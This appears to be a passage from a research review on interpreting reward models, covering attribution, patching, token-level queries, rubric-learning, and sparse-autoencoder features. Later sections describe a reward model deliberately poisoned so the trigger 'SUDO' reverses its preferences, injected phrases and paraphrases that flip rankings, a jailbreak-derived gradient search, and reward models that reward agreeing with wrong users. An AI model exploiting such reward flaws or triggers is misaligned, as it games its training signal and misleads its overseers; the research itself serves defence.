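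ArmoRM's figures need separate caution. Its final score has no single direction because the weights on the 19 qualities change with the prompt. Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions, so the attribution breaks down a different quantity from the score ArmoRM gives.

The broader finding, that attribution is a poor guide to causes, is much better supported, mostly by evidence from policies. McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects on 1,209 prompts. Early layers had direct effects close to zero, but removing them had large total effects. The last layers had hardly any effect beyond the direct one. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that writes mathematical formulas and found that attribution consistently picked out more components than the task needed. Nadaf claims that the mismatch is greater in reward models than in models that generate text, but did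 not run the same test on a policy.

A more convincing test would use many pairs of equal length that differ in one respect. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched a policy and averaged the results over a set of contrasting pairs. Four blocks in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the effect, and the first layer did not dominate as it did in Nadaf's helpfulness pair. The different model and task may explain some of the contrast, but the result shows that patching does not always trace the effect to the first layer.

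Patching on that scale takes a lot of compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes an approximation that takes less. It multiplies the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each component's activity changes, by the difference in that activity between the two inputs. This scores every component at once, including effects that pass through later layers. The method needs a single number to take the gradient of, and a reward model outputs one. But its accuracy varies between networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) checked a method of this kind on two models that control robots and found a rank correlation with patching of 0.97 for one and 0.10 for the other. Anyone applying the method to a reward model would first have to check it against real patching.

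### What one number hides

A single output is easy to split up, but researchers can learn little from it about why the network produced it. An accurate but curt response and a warm but wrong one can both score 3. Skywork's final state has 4,096 entries, and with σ held fixed, the state can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

The 65 contributions provide some detail that the total does not, but they are also only numbers. If the last MLP contributes 5.6 points, the researcher still does not know whether it responded to accuracy, politeness or length. A policy's output is more informative here. When Lincroft and colleagues put an intermediate state through the output layer, they got "France" and "Paris", which show what the network was processing. The Reward Lens, applied to a reward model's intermediate state, gives a number such as 1.2. The researcher has to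 compare well-chosen texts or train a sparse autoencoder to find out what that number represents.

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes splitting the score by purpose, into a weighted sum over circuits plus a remainder. Each circuit is a group of components that handles one sort of case. This split would come closer to explaining the score, but the paper is a position paper without experiments, and its proposal relies on patching to confirm that a circuit does what it appears to do.

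A single output may also make causes harder to find. Nadaf suggests that it allows more redundant pathways, because the other components can compensate for a missing one in any way that restores the total. In a policy, they would have to restore the relative scores of many tokens. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require running the same experiment on a reward model and a policy built from the same base network.

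### Giving a policy a single number

Researchers who study policies rarely try to explain all 128,000 token scores. They choose two tokens and explain the difference. A common test prompt reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the measure is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", known as the logit difference. With u for a token's list of weights in the output layer, the difference is

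u_Mary · h_final − u_John · h_final = (u_Mary − u_John) · h_final.

This has the same form as the reward, with u_Mary − u_John in place of w_r and no constant, so the policy also has one number to explain and one direction to measure along. The contributions of its components add up as they do in a reward model, with the same complication from the norm. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this one most, partly because it is easy to split among components. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) split one token's lead of 4.31 points over another with σ held fixed, and the parts added up to within 0.04 of the exact figure.

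With a policy, the researcher still has to choose the tokens and the measure, and the choice affects the findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall. The last token of the subject looked far more important when the measure was the probability of the right answer than when it was the logit difference. A reward head removes the choice of tokens and measure, though the researcher still has to pick the preference pairs.

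A logit difference covers only one token, but many safety questions concern whole answers. For these, a researcher can compare the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the two responses in a preference pair, log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x). This difference is also a single number, and it can be computed on the same existing preference pairs used for a reward model. But it can't be split into contributions along one fixed direction, as a reward can with w_r. It sums terms from every token of both responses, each with its own final state, and converting logits to log-probabilities is nonlinear.

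Patching and removal still work on such a number. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored how strongly each policy favoured a target behaviour over an alternative, then measured how the score changed when they set one component's output to zero. Their tasks included answering from a supplied text that contradicts what the model learned in training, writing with a given sentiment, and summarising. On the same input, some components raised the score while others lowered it, and changing one component sometimes reversed the outcome. Training on preference pairs without a reward model often weakened the opposing components but did not always remove them. Zhang and colleagues state that the components' effects need not add up to the output.

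A policy can therefore have two of Nadaf's three advantages, a single target and ready-made contrasts, even for long answers. For a single token, it also has the third, a fixed direction, once someone has chosen the tokens to compare. Only the reward model offers a fixed direction that covers a whole response and splits its score into parts. Splitting the score takes seconds but cannot identify causes. Patching can identify them, but it needs one run per component in either network, so for causal questions a reward model saves little time over a policy of the same size.

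## What can be learned by querying a reward model from outside

Attribution and patching need access to a network's weights and internal activity, but a researcher can also study a reward model by submitting text and examining the scores. Michaud and colleagues did something similar with hand-made grid-world images. Each score takes one run of the model, and the researcher can score any response, including text that no policy would write. They don't have to sample long answers from a chatbot until the behaviour of interest appears.

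The advantage that Interconnects claimed for auditing reward models comes from access to them. It would be just as large if nobody could explain how a reward model's parameters produce a score, so it is not evidence that the internals are simpler than a policy's.

A policy can also score a finished response without sampling. One run gives the probability the policy would have assigned to each token, and together these give the log-probability of the whole response. For one-token answers, querying a policy takes less compute than querying a reward model, because one run covers the policy's entire vocabulary while a reward model needs a run for each token. But developers train a reward model's score to track quality alone, while a policy's log-probability depends on how common a phrase is, how long it is and whether it fits the grammar, as well as on anything the policy has learned about good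 answers.

### Every one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Gemma 2, including words, word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Nine, including ArmoRM, came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters.

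Two models from the same developer ranked the answers very differently. The one built on Gemma 2 put "LOVE" first and "felicity" second. It also placed "sonder" above "wonder" and "hope", although a writer invented that word only in 2012, for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The model built on Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model ranked words for rape and murder, slurs and profanity lowest, while the Llama model's lowest-ranked answers were mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues think the Gemma model's ranking reflects training for harmlessness and the Llama model's reflects training for helpfulness. They could not check this, because developers document their training data poorly.

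All ten rankings of the whole vocabulary were positively correlated. They were more alike for models that placed close together on RewardBench and, to a lesser degree, for models with the same base network. In every model, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher, so the scores distinguish more finely among good answers than among bad ones. This may suit a training method that pushes the policy towards high scores.

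The wording of the question changed which words the models' scores distinguished most sharply. Christian and colleagues used published lists that rate how positive or negative English words are. When they asked for the greatest thing, the same difference in positivity changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. When they asked for the worst thing, negative words scored higher, and on average the score became more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five models showed this individually. People similarly focus on attractions when asked which of two holidays to choose and on drawbacks when asked which to cancel.

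Annotators usually choose the better of two responses. Christian and colleagues see a risk for safety training in this framing, because it may leave the reward model less able to tell bad responses apart. In their experiment, the scores reward models gave to answers for a "best" question were not the reverse of those for a "worst" question. "Sonder", "depends" and "impossible" all scored well on both. The experiment changed only the question put to models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that asking annotators for the worse response would help.

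The models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones, and all ten did so when the question asked for the "best" thing. Much of this was because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for positivity, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the base network, which learned word frequencies during pretraining.

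### Words for groups of people

Both models described above ranked words for minority groups near the bottom. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" came second from last. The name of any group is an odd answer to the question, so a middling score would be no surprise, but this word scored below strings of meaningless punctuation. Christian and colleagues explain the low scores by saying that such words appear mostly in the rejected responses of harmlessness data. Hate-speech detectors have a similar fault and flag harmless sentences that contain the word "Muslim".

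The human rankings used for comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices. They ranked "Black people" about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th with the visitors and 5,913th with the models. "Universe", the visitors' top choice, ranked 320th with the models.

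Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between a reward model's ranking and the visitors' ranking, and 0.55 between the rankings of two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the visitors would order two random items the same way about 65 per cent of the time, and two reward models would do so about 78 per cent of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The top item was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM and "Sports bra" for another model.

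The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, so some of the gap between people and models doesn't reflect flaws in the models. The disagreement between models is harder to explain, since all ten scored identical text and their developers built them for the same purpose. A researcher who audits one reward model learns little about another, even if both do well on RewardBench.

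### The same question put to policies

Christian and colleagues also examined the log-probabilities that language models assign to one-token answers. They report that the rankings from fine-tuned models were uninformative because common tokens such as "The" and "A" ranked too highly, and that a different prompt might have produced answers closer to the reward models'.

Their published rankings are kinder to policies than this summary suggests. They cover ten versions of Google's Gemma, five that only continue text and five that Google tuned to follow instructions. "The" came first for four of the five untuned versions but for only one of the tuned ones. The other four tuned versions put "Love" first, and "A" was not among the top twenty for any of the five. Three networks of the same size and design illustrate the pattern:

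| Network | Highest-ranked answers, ignoring repeats and capitals | Lowest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, untuned | The, A, I, Well, What, Oh | Mostly French words, many in old spellings |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | Love, a marker for bold type, Life, Hope, Connection, Joy | Mostly English words in old spellings, a few words for aggression |
| Reward model built on Gemma 2 2B | Love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope, bliss | Violent crimes, slurs, profanity |

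The tuned policy is about as informative as the reward model for the highest-ranked answers, but the reward model is more informative for the lowest-ranked ones. A policy gives a very low probability both to offensive text and to text with obsolete spellings, so the probability alone may not show why an answer ranks low. A reward model has to score these answers too, and its low scores suggest what it penalises.

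Christian and colleagues also added together a reward model's scores for each token as an answer to the "best" and "worst" questions. This put noncommittal answers at one end of the ranking and taboo words at the other. They found neither group when they added a policy's log-probabilities, although "Depends" appears in the top twenty for the largest tuned Gemma. Subtracting the log-probabilities for "worst" from those for "best" worked better. In the newer and larger versions, this gave a scale from love and happiness to suffering, much like the reward models' scale.

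Google did not train these Gemma models on any of the ten reward models, so the comparison cannot show how much can be learned about a reward model from a policy trained on it. A fairer test would subtract the reference model's log-probabilities from those of a policy trained on a known reward model. For a single prompt, the difference is the implicit reward up to scale and a constant. The subtraction would also stop "The" from scoring higher just because it is a common first word.

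### Describing a reward model in words

A person still has to find the pattern in a ranked list of tokens. Two methods from 2026 describe patterns automatically and then test the descriptions against the reward model.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, an OpenAI method that searches for a rubric, a written list of marking criteria, that leads a language model to make the same choices as the reward model. One language model, the writer, proposes rubrics. A second, fixed model, the judge, uses a rubric to compare two responses to a prompt and gives the probability that the first is better. ARGO scores the rubric by the KL divergence between this probability and the reward model's own. If the reward model's probability is 90 per cent, the penalty is 0.04 for a rubric that leads the judge to 80 per cent and 0.23 for one that leads it to 60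 per cent. Reinforcement learning trains the writer to produce rubrics with lower penalties, and feedback on earlier attempts is added to its next prompt.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first model's rubric ranked relevance and concrete deliverables above accuracy, with deliverables "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and using a confident tone. The experts' rubric penalised invented details, false claims to have used a tool, and tips that crowd out the answer. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the difference between the rubrics is not purely one of taste.

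A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of how web pages look, gave the most weight to content, layout and typography. In one pair, it scored the better-looking page higher even though some of that page's buttons didn't work. This behaviour can be described in one sentence, and a developer would want to know about it before training a policy to build websites.

The evidence for a rubric is how often a judge using it agrees with the reward model on pairs kept out of training. For the ordinary users' model, agreement reached about 76 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Some of that agreement comes from the judge itself, a capable reasoning model that would probably agree with the reward model fairly often without any rubric. Early rubrics for the experts' model had explicit caps and weights for combining the criteria. Later ones scored better after dropping most of these and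 leaving the judge to weigh the criteria. Part of the explanation therefore moved from the readable rubric into the judge, which is another opaque network.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding test. A language model, the explainer, reads a prompt and two responses and names behaviours that may have earned one response the higher score, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process". An editing model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. *RewardExplainer* first trains the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then to prefer explanations that passed the test over those that failed.

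The evaluation of RewardExplainer used three reward models and 300 unseen response pairs, with three explanations for each pair. It compared RewardExplainer with GPT-4o and Contrastive Explanations, an earlier method that varies responses along a fixed list of attributes. In a separate check, a language model saw only the explanation and the two responses, and chose which response fitted the explanation better. The ranges below cover the three reward models and, for RewardExplainer, three different explainer networks.

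| Method | Passes when added | Passes when removed | Passes both | Explanation fits the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| RewardExplainer, imitation only | 37–50% | 33–50% | 25–40% | 61–80% |
| RewardExplainer, after feedback | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% | 82–92% |

Feedback from the reward model helps, and repeated training runs on one of the three models gave nearly the same results. But more than half of the finished explainer's explanations still fail at least one edit. The last column shows how misleading a plausible explanation can be. The explanations usually describe correctly how the winning response differs from the losing one, but the reward model may have scored the response highly for some other reason. ARGO relies on agreement on held-out pairs, which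 cannot detect this error.

The edits can also change more than they are meant to. One proposed explanation was that the reward model prefers a direct answer before any context. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the lower-scoring response contained the contradictory claims that cattle have wings or the ability to fly and that they are not naturally capable of flight. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. That edit made the response more direct, but it also clarified which claim was correct. Language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should, but these raters may miss such confounds.

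In another example, a successful explanation revealed that the reward model favored a response for appearing to work through the problem. The prompt asked for v in 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. One response worked through the algebra in steps and arrived at 24, and the other just gave 4. Both were wrong, but the first scored 4.8 and the second 2.4. Removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6, more than the original gap.

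He and colleagues used such explanations to repair the reward models. From 50 pairs they identified six suspect preferences, including padding, polished wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They rewrote rejected responses to include these features and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, and across the three models ordinary data achieved about 60 to 70 per cent of the gain from targeted data. The targeted data did better for all three, which is modest evidence that the explanations identified real faults.

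### Reading the preference data instead

If a reward model only summarises people's choices, a researcher might skip it and study the choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, but they apply it to the text of the preference pairs and never look inside a reward model or a policy. (Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on reward models' internal activity.)

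The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. An autoencoder then expresses the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature in words after reading pairs where the feature is strong, and a second model checks the description on other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

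Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair are equally cautious, the annotators' choices contain no information about caution. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the paper's seven datasets, received the same instructions. The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. The responses in Community Alignment came from one model, prompted to give answers with diverse values, and differ mainly in topic.

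In data from LMArena, where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. By contrast, annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, marked down responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains one reward model on contradictory preferences. Relabelling the harmful LMArena examples improved safety results on RewardBench 2 by a reported 37 per cent without reducing overall performance.

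Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by using them to predict annotators' choices and comparing the result with a reward model trained on the same data. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The features therefore recover about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers also examined 5,000 pairs for which annotators had written down their reasons. The reason matched one of the four active features in 60 per cent of cases, against 33 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random. These figures don't measure how well the method handles correctness, because the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

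Data analysis works before anyone has trained a reward model and when developers fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. It can also help trace a fault to its source. For example, counting how often words for minority groups appear in rejected responses would test Christian and colleagues' explanation for the low scores.

The only way to learn how a reward model extends the annotators' choices to new text is to test the trained model. It will score differences in caution even if its training pairs never varied in caution, and those scores can't come from the annotators. It can also learn the wrong rule from faultless data, as Michaud and colleagues' grid-world network did.

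ARGO hints that a reward model may also be easier to describe than the user choices it was trained on. Rubrics trained on the reward model's choices reached 76 per cent accuracy, while rubrics trained on the users' choices reached 64 per cent. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in human judgement. But if this test, like their others, measured agreement with the reward model, it favoured the rubrics trained on that model's choices.

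### Inputs that nobody tries

Every method in this section tests a reward model only on the text that someone submits. Christian and colleagues scored every one-token answer, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. At a thousand scores a second, scoring them all would take about six months, and scoring every three-token answer would take about 66,000 years.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to find text that bypasses chatbots' safety training. The method starts from a string of placeholders, uses the reward model's gradient to pick out token swaps that should raise or lower the score, and repeats. It therefore needs the network's weights, but it doesn't explain what the network computes.

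They ran the search on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. As an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, "LOVE" alone had scored 4.6. A three-token answer made up of a bold-type marker, "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4, so combining a word with formatting, which the one-token search could not do, roughly doubled the reward. Many of the best longer answers were ungrammatical. The word "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, as though the model penalised any mention of the group. Different starting strings led to different results, so the search can find extreme answers but cannot show that they are the most extreme.

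Suppose a reward model gave ten extra points to any response containing a particular phrase. ARGO's agreement rate would hardly change if its test pairs didn't contain the phrase, and RewardExplainer could not identify a behaviour that neither response displayed. Both methods use existing responses, while a policy in training writes new ones and can produce text that no auditor thought to submit.

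## What has been found inside reward models

Looking inside a reward model can help researchers choose which texts to test it on. If an internal feature lowers the score whenever a web address appears, they can write responses with and without addresses and compare the scores. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to search for such features.

### A preference model that marked down web addresses

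In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six layers of a preference model (another name for a reward model). The model had about 7 billion parameters and had been trained on part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Removing every feature separately and rerunning the model would have taken too long, so the researchers used the gradient to estimate each feature's effect. They then removed the 300 features with the largest estimates, one at a time, and measured how the model's score changed.

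One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended reply, the reward model scored it −7.19, lower than a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature did not close this gap. Part of the difference came from punctuation, which also raised the score.

Several features responded to pieces of web addresses, such as the "://" after "https" or the slash after ".com", and all of them lowered the score. A made-up address scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris, even after the researchers removed the five strongest of these features.

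The model also gave a correct answer about the capital of France a higher score when "Thank you. No problem!" was added. Four features responded to parts of the phrase. Removing them brought the score back to that of the plain answer for one wording, but the score stayed higher for another. Telling the user "You're right" and "I stand corrected" also raised the score, and removing three features undid only some of the increase. A policy trained on this model could earn reward by agreeing with users who are wrong.

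Removing these features changes the score, but the features rarely account for the whole effect. One likely reason is that an autoencoder can split a concept across several features. For example, the model penalised repeated text, and the researchers evened out the scores of several repetitive replies only when they removed two features together.

The researchers also examined only the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, so they would have missed any feature that matters mainly in close decisions. The autoencoder for the deepest layer they tried, layer 20, reconstructed the model's internal state badly. Features for film titles and famous people looked important, but the researchers could not turn them into a successful test.

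### Would reading the examples have been enough?

A reader of these results objected that the same flaws might be found without an autoencoder. A developer can read highly scored responses, notice that many contain "thank you", add the phrase to other responses and see whether their scores rise. The reader said that AI companies already do this and find strong unwanted preferences, such as one for long answers.

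The researchers accepted that their method, as it stood, was not a good way to search a large dataset for unknown flaws. They defended the narrower use of comparing two responses when one scores higher for no good reason. The features can then show every relevant difference between them, including any the developer introduced by accident. For example, someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length may also remove its final full stop. RewardExplainer's edit to the answer about flying cattle had the same problem.

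Neither side tested whether people find more flaws in the same amount of time with an autoencoder than without one. Another reader counted phrases in HH-RLHF and found that the counts could explain where the model had learned to penalize web addresses. Counting took much less work than training six autoencoders, but the reader already knew which phrases to count.

The researchers also questioned whether reward models would be needed if adjusting a chatbot's features directly worked well enough. To make a chatbot more honest, for example, developers could look for an honesty feature in the reward model and train the chatbot to score well on it. Or they could find an honesty feature in the chatbot itself and amplify it, as Anthropic did with a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

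However, developers can adjust a feature directly only if they know which one they want. Nobody intended to penalise web addresses, so nobody would have looked for that feature in a chatbot to correct it. The reward model's features are more useful for finding unintended preferences than for installing ones developers have chosen.

### From features to descriptions

Nobody can read through thousands of unnamed features. *SAFER* narrows them down by comparing preferred and rejected responses in safety data. It gives each feature the score

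s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ is the feature's total activity on the preferred responses and h⁻ its total on the rejected ones. C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 20, a feature with totals of 30 and 10 scores 20/60, or 0.33. A feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 0.08.

*SAFER* applied this to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using autoencoders with 16,384 features. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, read passages that activated the top-ranked features and rated how relevant each feature was to safety. The researchers kept the 32 features with the highest rating. To check GPT-4o's ratings, people also rated 500 randomly chosen features, and they agreed with GPT-4o on more than 80 per cent of them.

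This is good agreement about subject matter, but a feature's subject may not show how it affects the reward. The top-ranked feature had a score of 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. By the formula, a positive score means the feature was more active in the preferred, safer responses. Refusals often mention the harm in question, so the feature may activate on the topic of harm in both preferred and rejected responses. A reader with only the description would probably guess that the feature lowers the reward.

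### A score built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the autoencoder inside the reward model. In their design, called SARM, the score is a weighted sum of features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M,

where z is a feature's activity, w is its weight in the reward head and M is the number of features.

They first trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using only the last token of each sentence, hoping to find features for the meaning of whole sentences. They then discarded the layers above that one, attached a reward head to the features, froze the autoencoder, and trained the head and the remaining layers on preference pairs. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any response.

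In SARM, no layer or norm comes after the features, so deleting a term from the sum changes the score by exactly the size of that term. This removes a problem that complicates attribution in ordinary reward models. However, an ordinary transformer with half the depth of the original computes the features, and SARM does not explain how that transformer works.

GPT-4o again wrote the descriptions, this time from passages in a separate set of preference data:

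| Description | Weight | One passage that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The end of a worked answer, giving a mass of 247 g |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer any other questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Instructions to delete the evidence of a hack |

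The weights have the signs one would hope for, but an offer to answer more questions has nothing to do with ethics. Chatbots often end a refusal with such an offer, so the feature may track the polite language of refusals. If so, SARM rewards a habit of phrasing that GPT-4o's description makes sound like a moral judgement. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in their preprint that nothing guarantees that the features match the concepts people care about.

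Zhang and colleagues also changed SARM's preferences by hand, multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts in RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, and hardly changed for anything else. The rise was certain wherever the feature was active, because the score is a weighted sum of features. The lack of change elsewhere is more informative, because it means that the feature was rarely active outside the intended cases.

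Making the reward score easier to take apart did not make the largest version of SARM less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a Skywork reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with random weights, the score fell to 68.4, so the trained features help the model to judge. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other open reward model in the comparison. Those models were all much larger, so the comparison cannot show whether size or the sparse features reduced the smaller versions' accuracy.

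### Why rewording can reverse a preference

A reward model sometimes ranks two responses correctly, then reverses the ranking after a change that should not matter. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), one response correctly says the Declaration of Independence was officially signed on 2 August 1776, and the other says 4 July. The ranking reversed when the researchers added a warning to the correct response saying it might be harmful or misleading, and a note to the wrong one saying it was helpful and safe.

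They used three kinds of change on four reward models:

- For paraphrases, they found the words to which the score was most sensitive and had GPT-4o reword them, repeating this until the ranking reversed.
- For injected phrases, they added warnings and reassurances like those in the example. (People might reasonably mark down an answer with a false warning, so this change is less innocent than a paraphrase.)
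- For the backdoor, they used a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data, so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

The researchers kept only the cases in which the change succeeded, so their results concern the causes of reversals and do not show how often ordinary rewording produces one.

They then trained a small classifier to tell changed pairs from unchanged ones, using internal activity from layer 12. For paraphrases of HH-RLHF responses in a Skywork model, the classifier was right 50.9 per cent of the time when given the raw activity, about as good as guessing, and 94.6 per cent of the time when given the autoencoder's features. The researchers conclude that reversals come from unstable features, which help to predict preferences in ordinary text but change sharply when the text is reworded.

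The classifier is weak evidence for that conclusion. GPT-4o wrote every paraphrase, so the features may only reflect GPT-4o's style. The main comparison did not include paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged, which would have helped to separate style from instability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the general point that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network, since the network may never use it.

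Suppressing the features better tests whether they cause the reversals. The researchers suppressed the ones that became more active after a change and counted how many rankings returned to the correct order. They also trained a correction that uses all the features to adjust the final score. The figures below are for HH-RLHF.

| Reward model | Change | Rankings restored by suppressing features | Rankings restored by the trained correction |
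|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Paraphrase | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| | Injected phrase | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | Paraphrase | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| | Injected phrase | 60.5% | 95.2% |
| Beaver 7B | Paraphrase | 25.5% | 65.3% |
| | Injected phrase | 39.3% | 100.0% |
| Poisoned 7B | Paraphrase | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| | Injected phrase | 50.4% | 92.0% |
| | Backdoor | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Suppression almost completely repaired the backdoor, so a small set of features appears to carry the effect of the word "SUDO". In every model, it repaired fewer than half of the reversals caused by paraphrases. The researchers suggest that a paraphrase's effect is spread across many words and features. The trained correction did far better on injected phrases, but it could learn to recognise the phrases and add points to compensate. Its success therefore does not show what went wrong inside the model.

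Suppressing the features linked to paraphrases also damaged correct rankings, and the Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0 to 59.6 per cent. The features may be useful in other tasks, which would make "unstable" a misleading name for them. Some of the loss may instead come from the method replacing the model's internal state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy of it.

### Nineteen scores with names

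Descriptions written after training can be wrong, so a developer might prefer to choose the names first and train the model to match them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted a developer to be able to see, for example, that 40 per cent of a response's score came from helpfulness and 60 per cent from length.

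ArmoRM learned from ratings as well as preference pairs. In a preference pair, a win by 5 points to 1 is recorded the same way as a win by 3 to 2. Wang and colleagues used eight datasets that together contain ratings of responses on 19 separate qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They froze a finished reward model built on Llama 3 8B and trained 19 reward heads to predict the ratings from its final internal state.

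Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted some of the verbosity score from each one:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity.

ArmoRM corrects each of its 19 scores for verbosity, with λᵢ setting the size of the correction. Each λᵢ is chosen so that the corrected score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. A small network then takes the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. The network should give more weight to safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and more to helpfulness when it poses a mathematics problem. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on.

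Because that underlying model stayed frozen, ArmoRM's 19 objectives cannot have changed its layers. They can have affected only the directions along which Nadaf measured the internal state. Nadaf finds that preferences form earlier and less consistently in ArmoRM than in Skywork's model and attributes this to the multiple objectives, but any difference in the layers themselves must come from the earlier, single-score training or from the base network.

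An informal audit in 2026 tested whether each of ArmoRM's 19 heads measures the attribute it is named after. For each head, the auditor counted how often it gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only 1 head passed, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset.

HelpSteer2 includes separate ratings of each response for five qualities, so the auditor could also build pairs of responses that differed mainly in one quality. A head should do best on the pairs that differ mainly in its own quality.

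| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, one response better overall | HelpSteer2, pairs differing mainly in that quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

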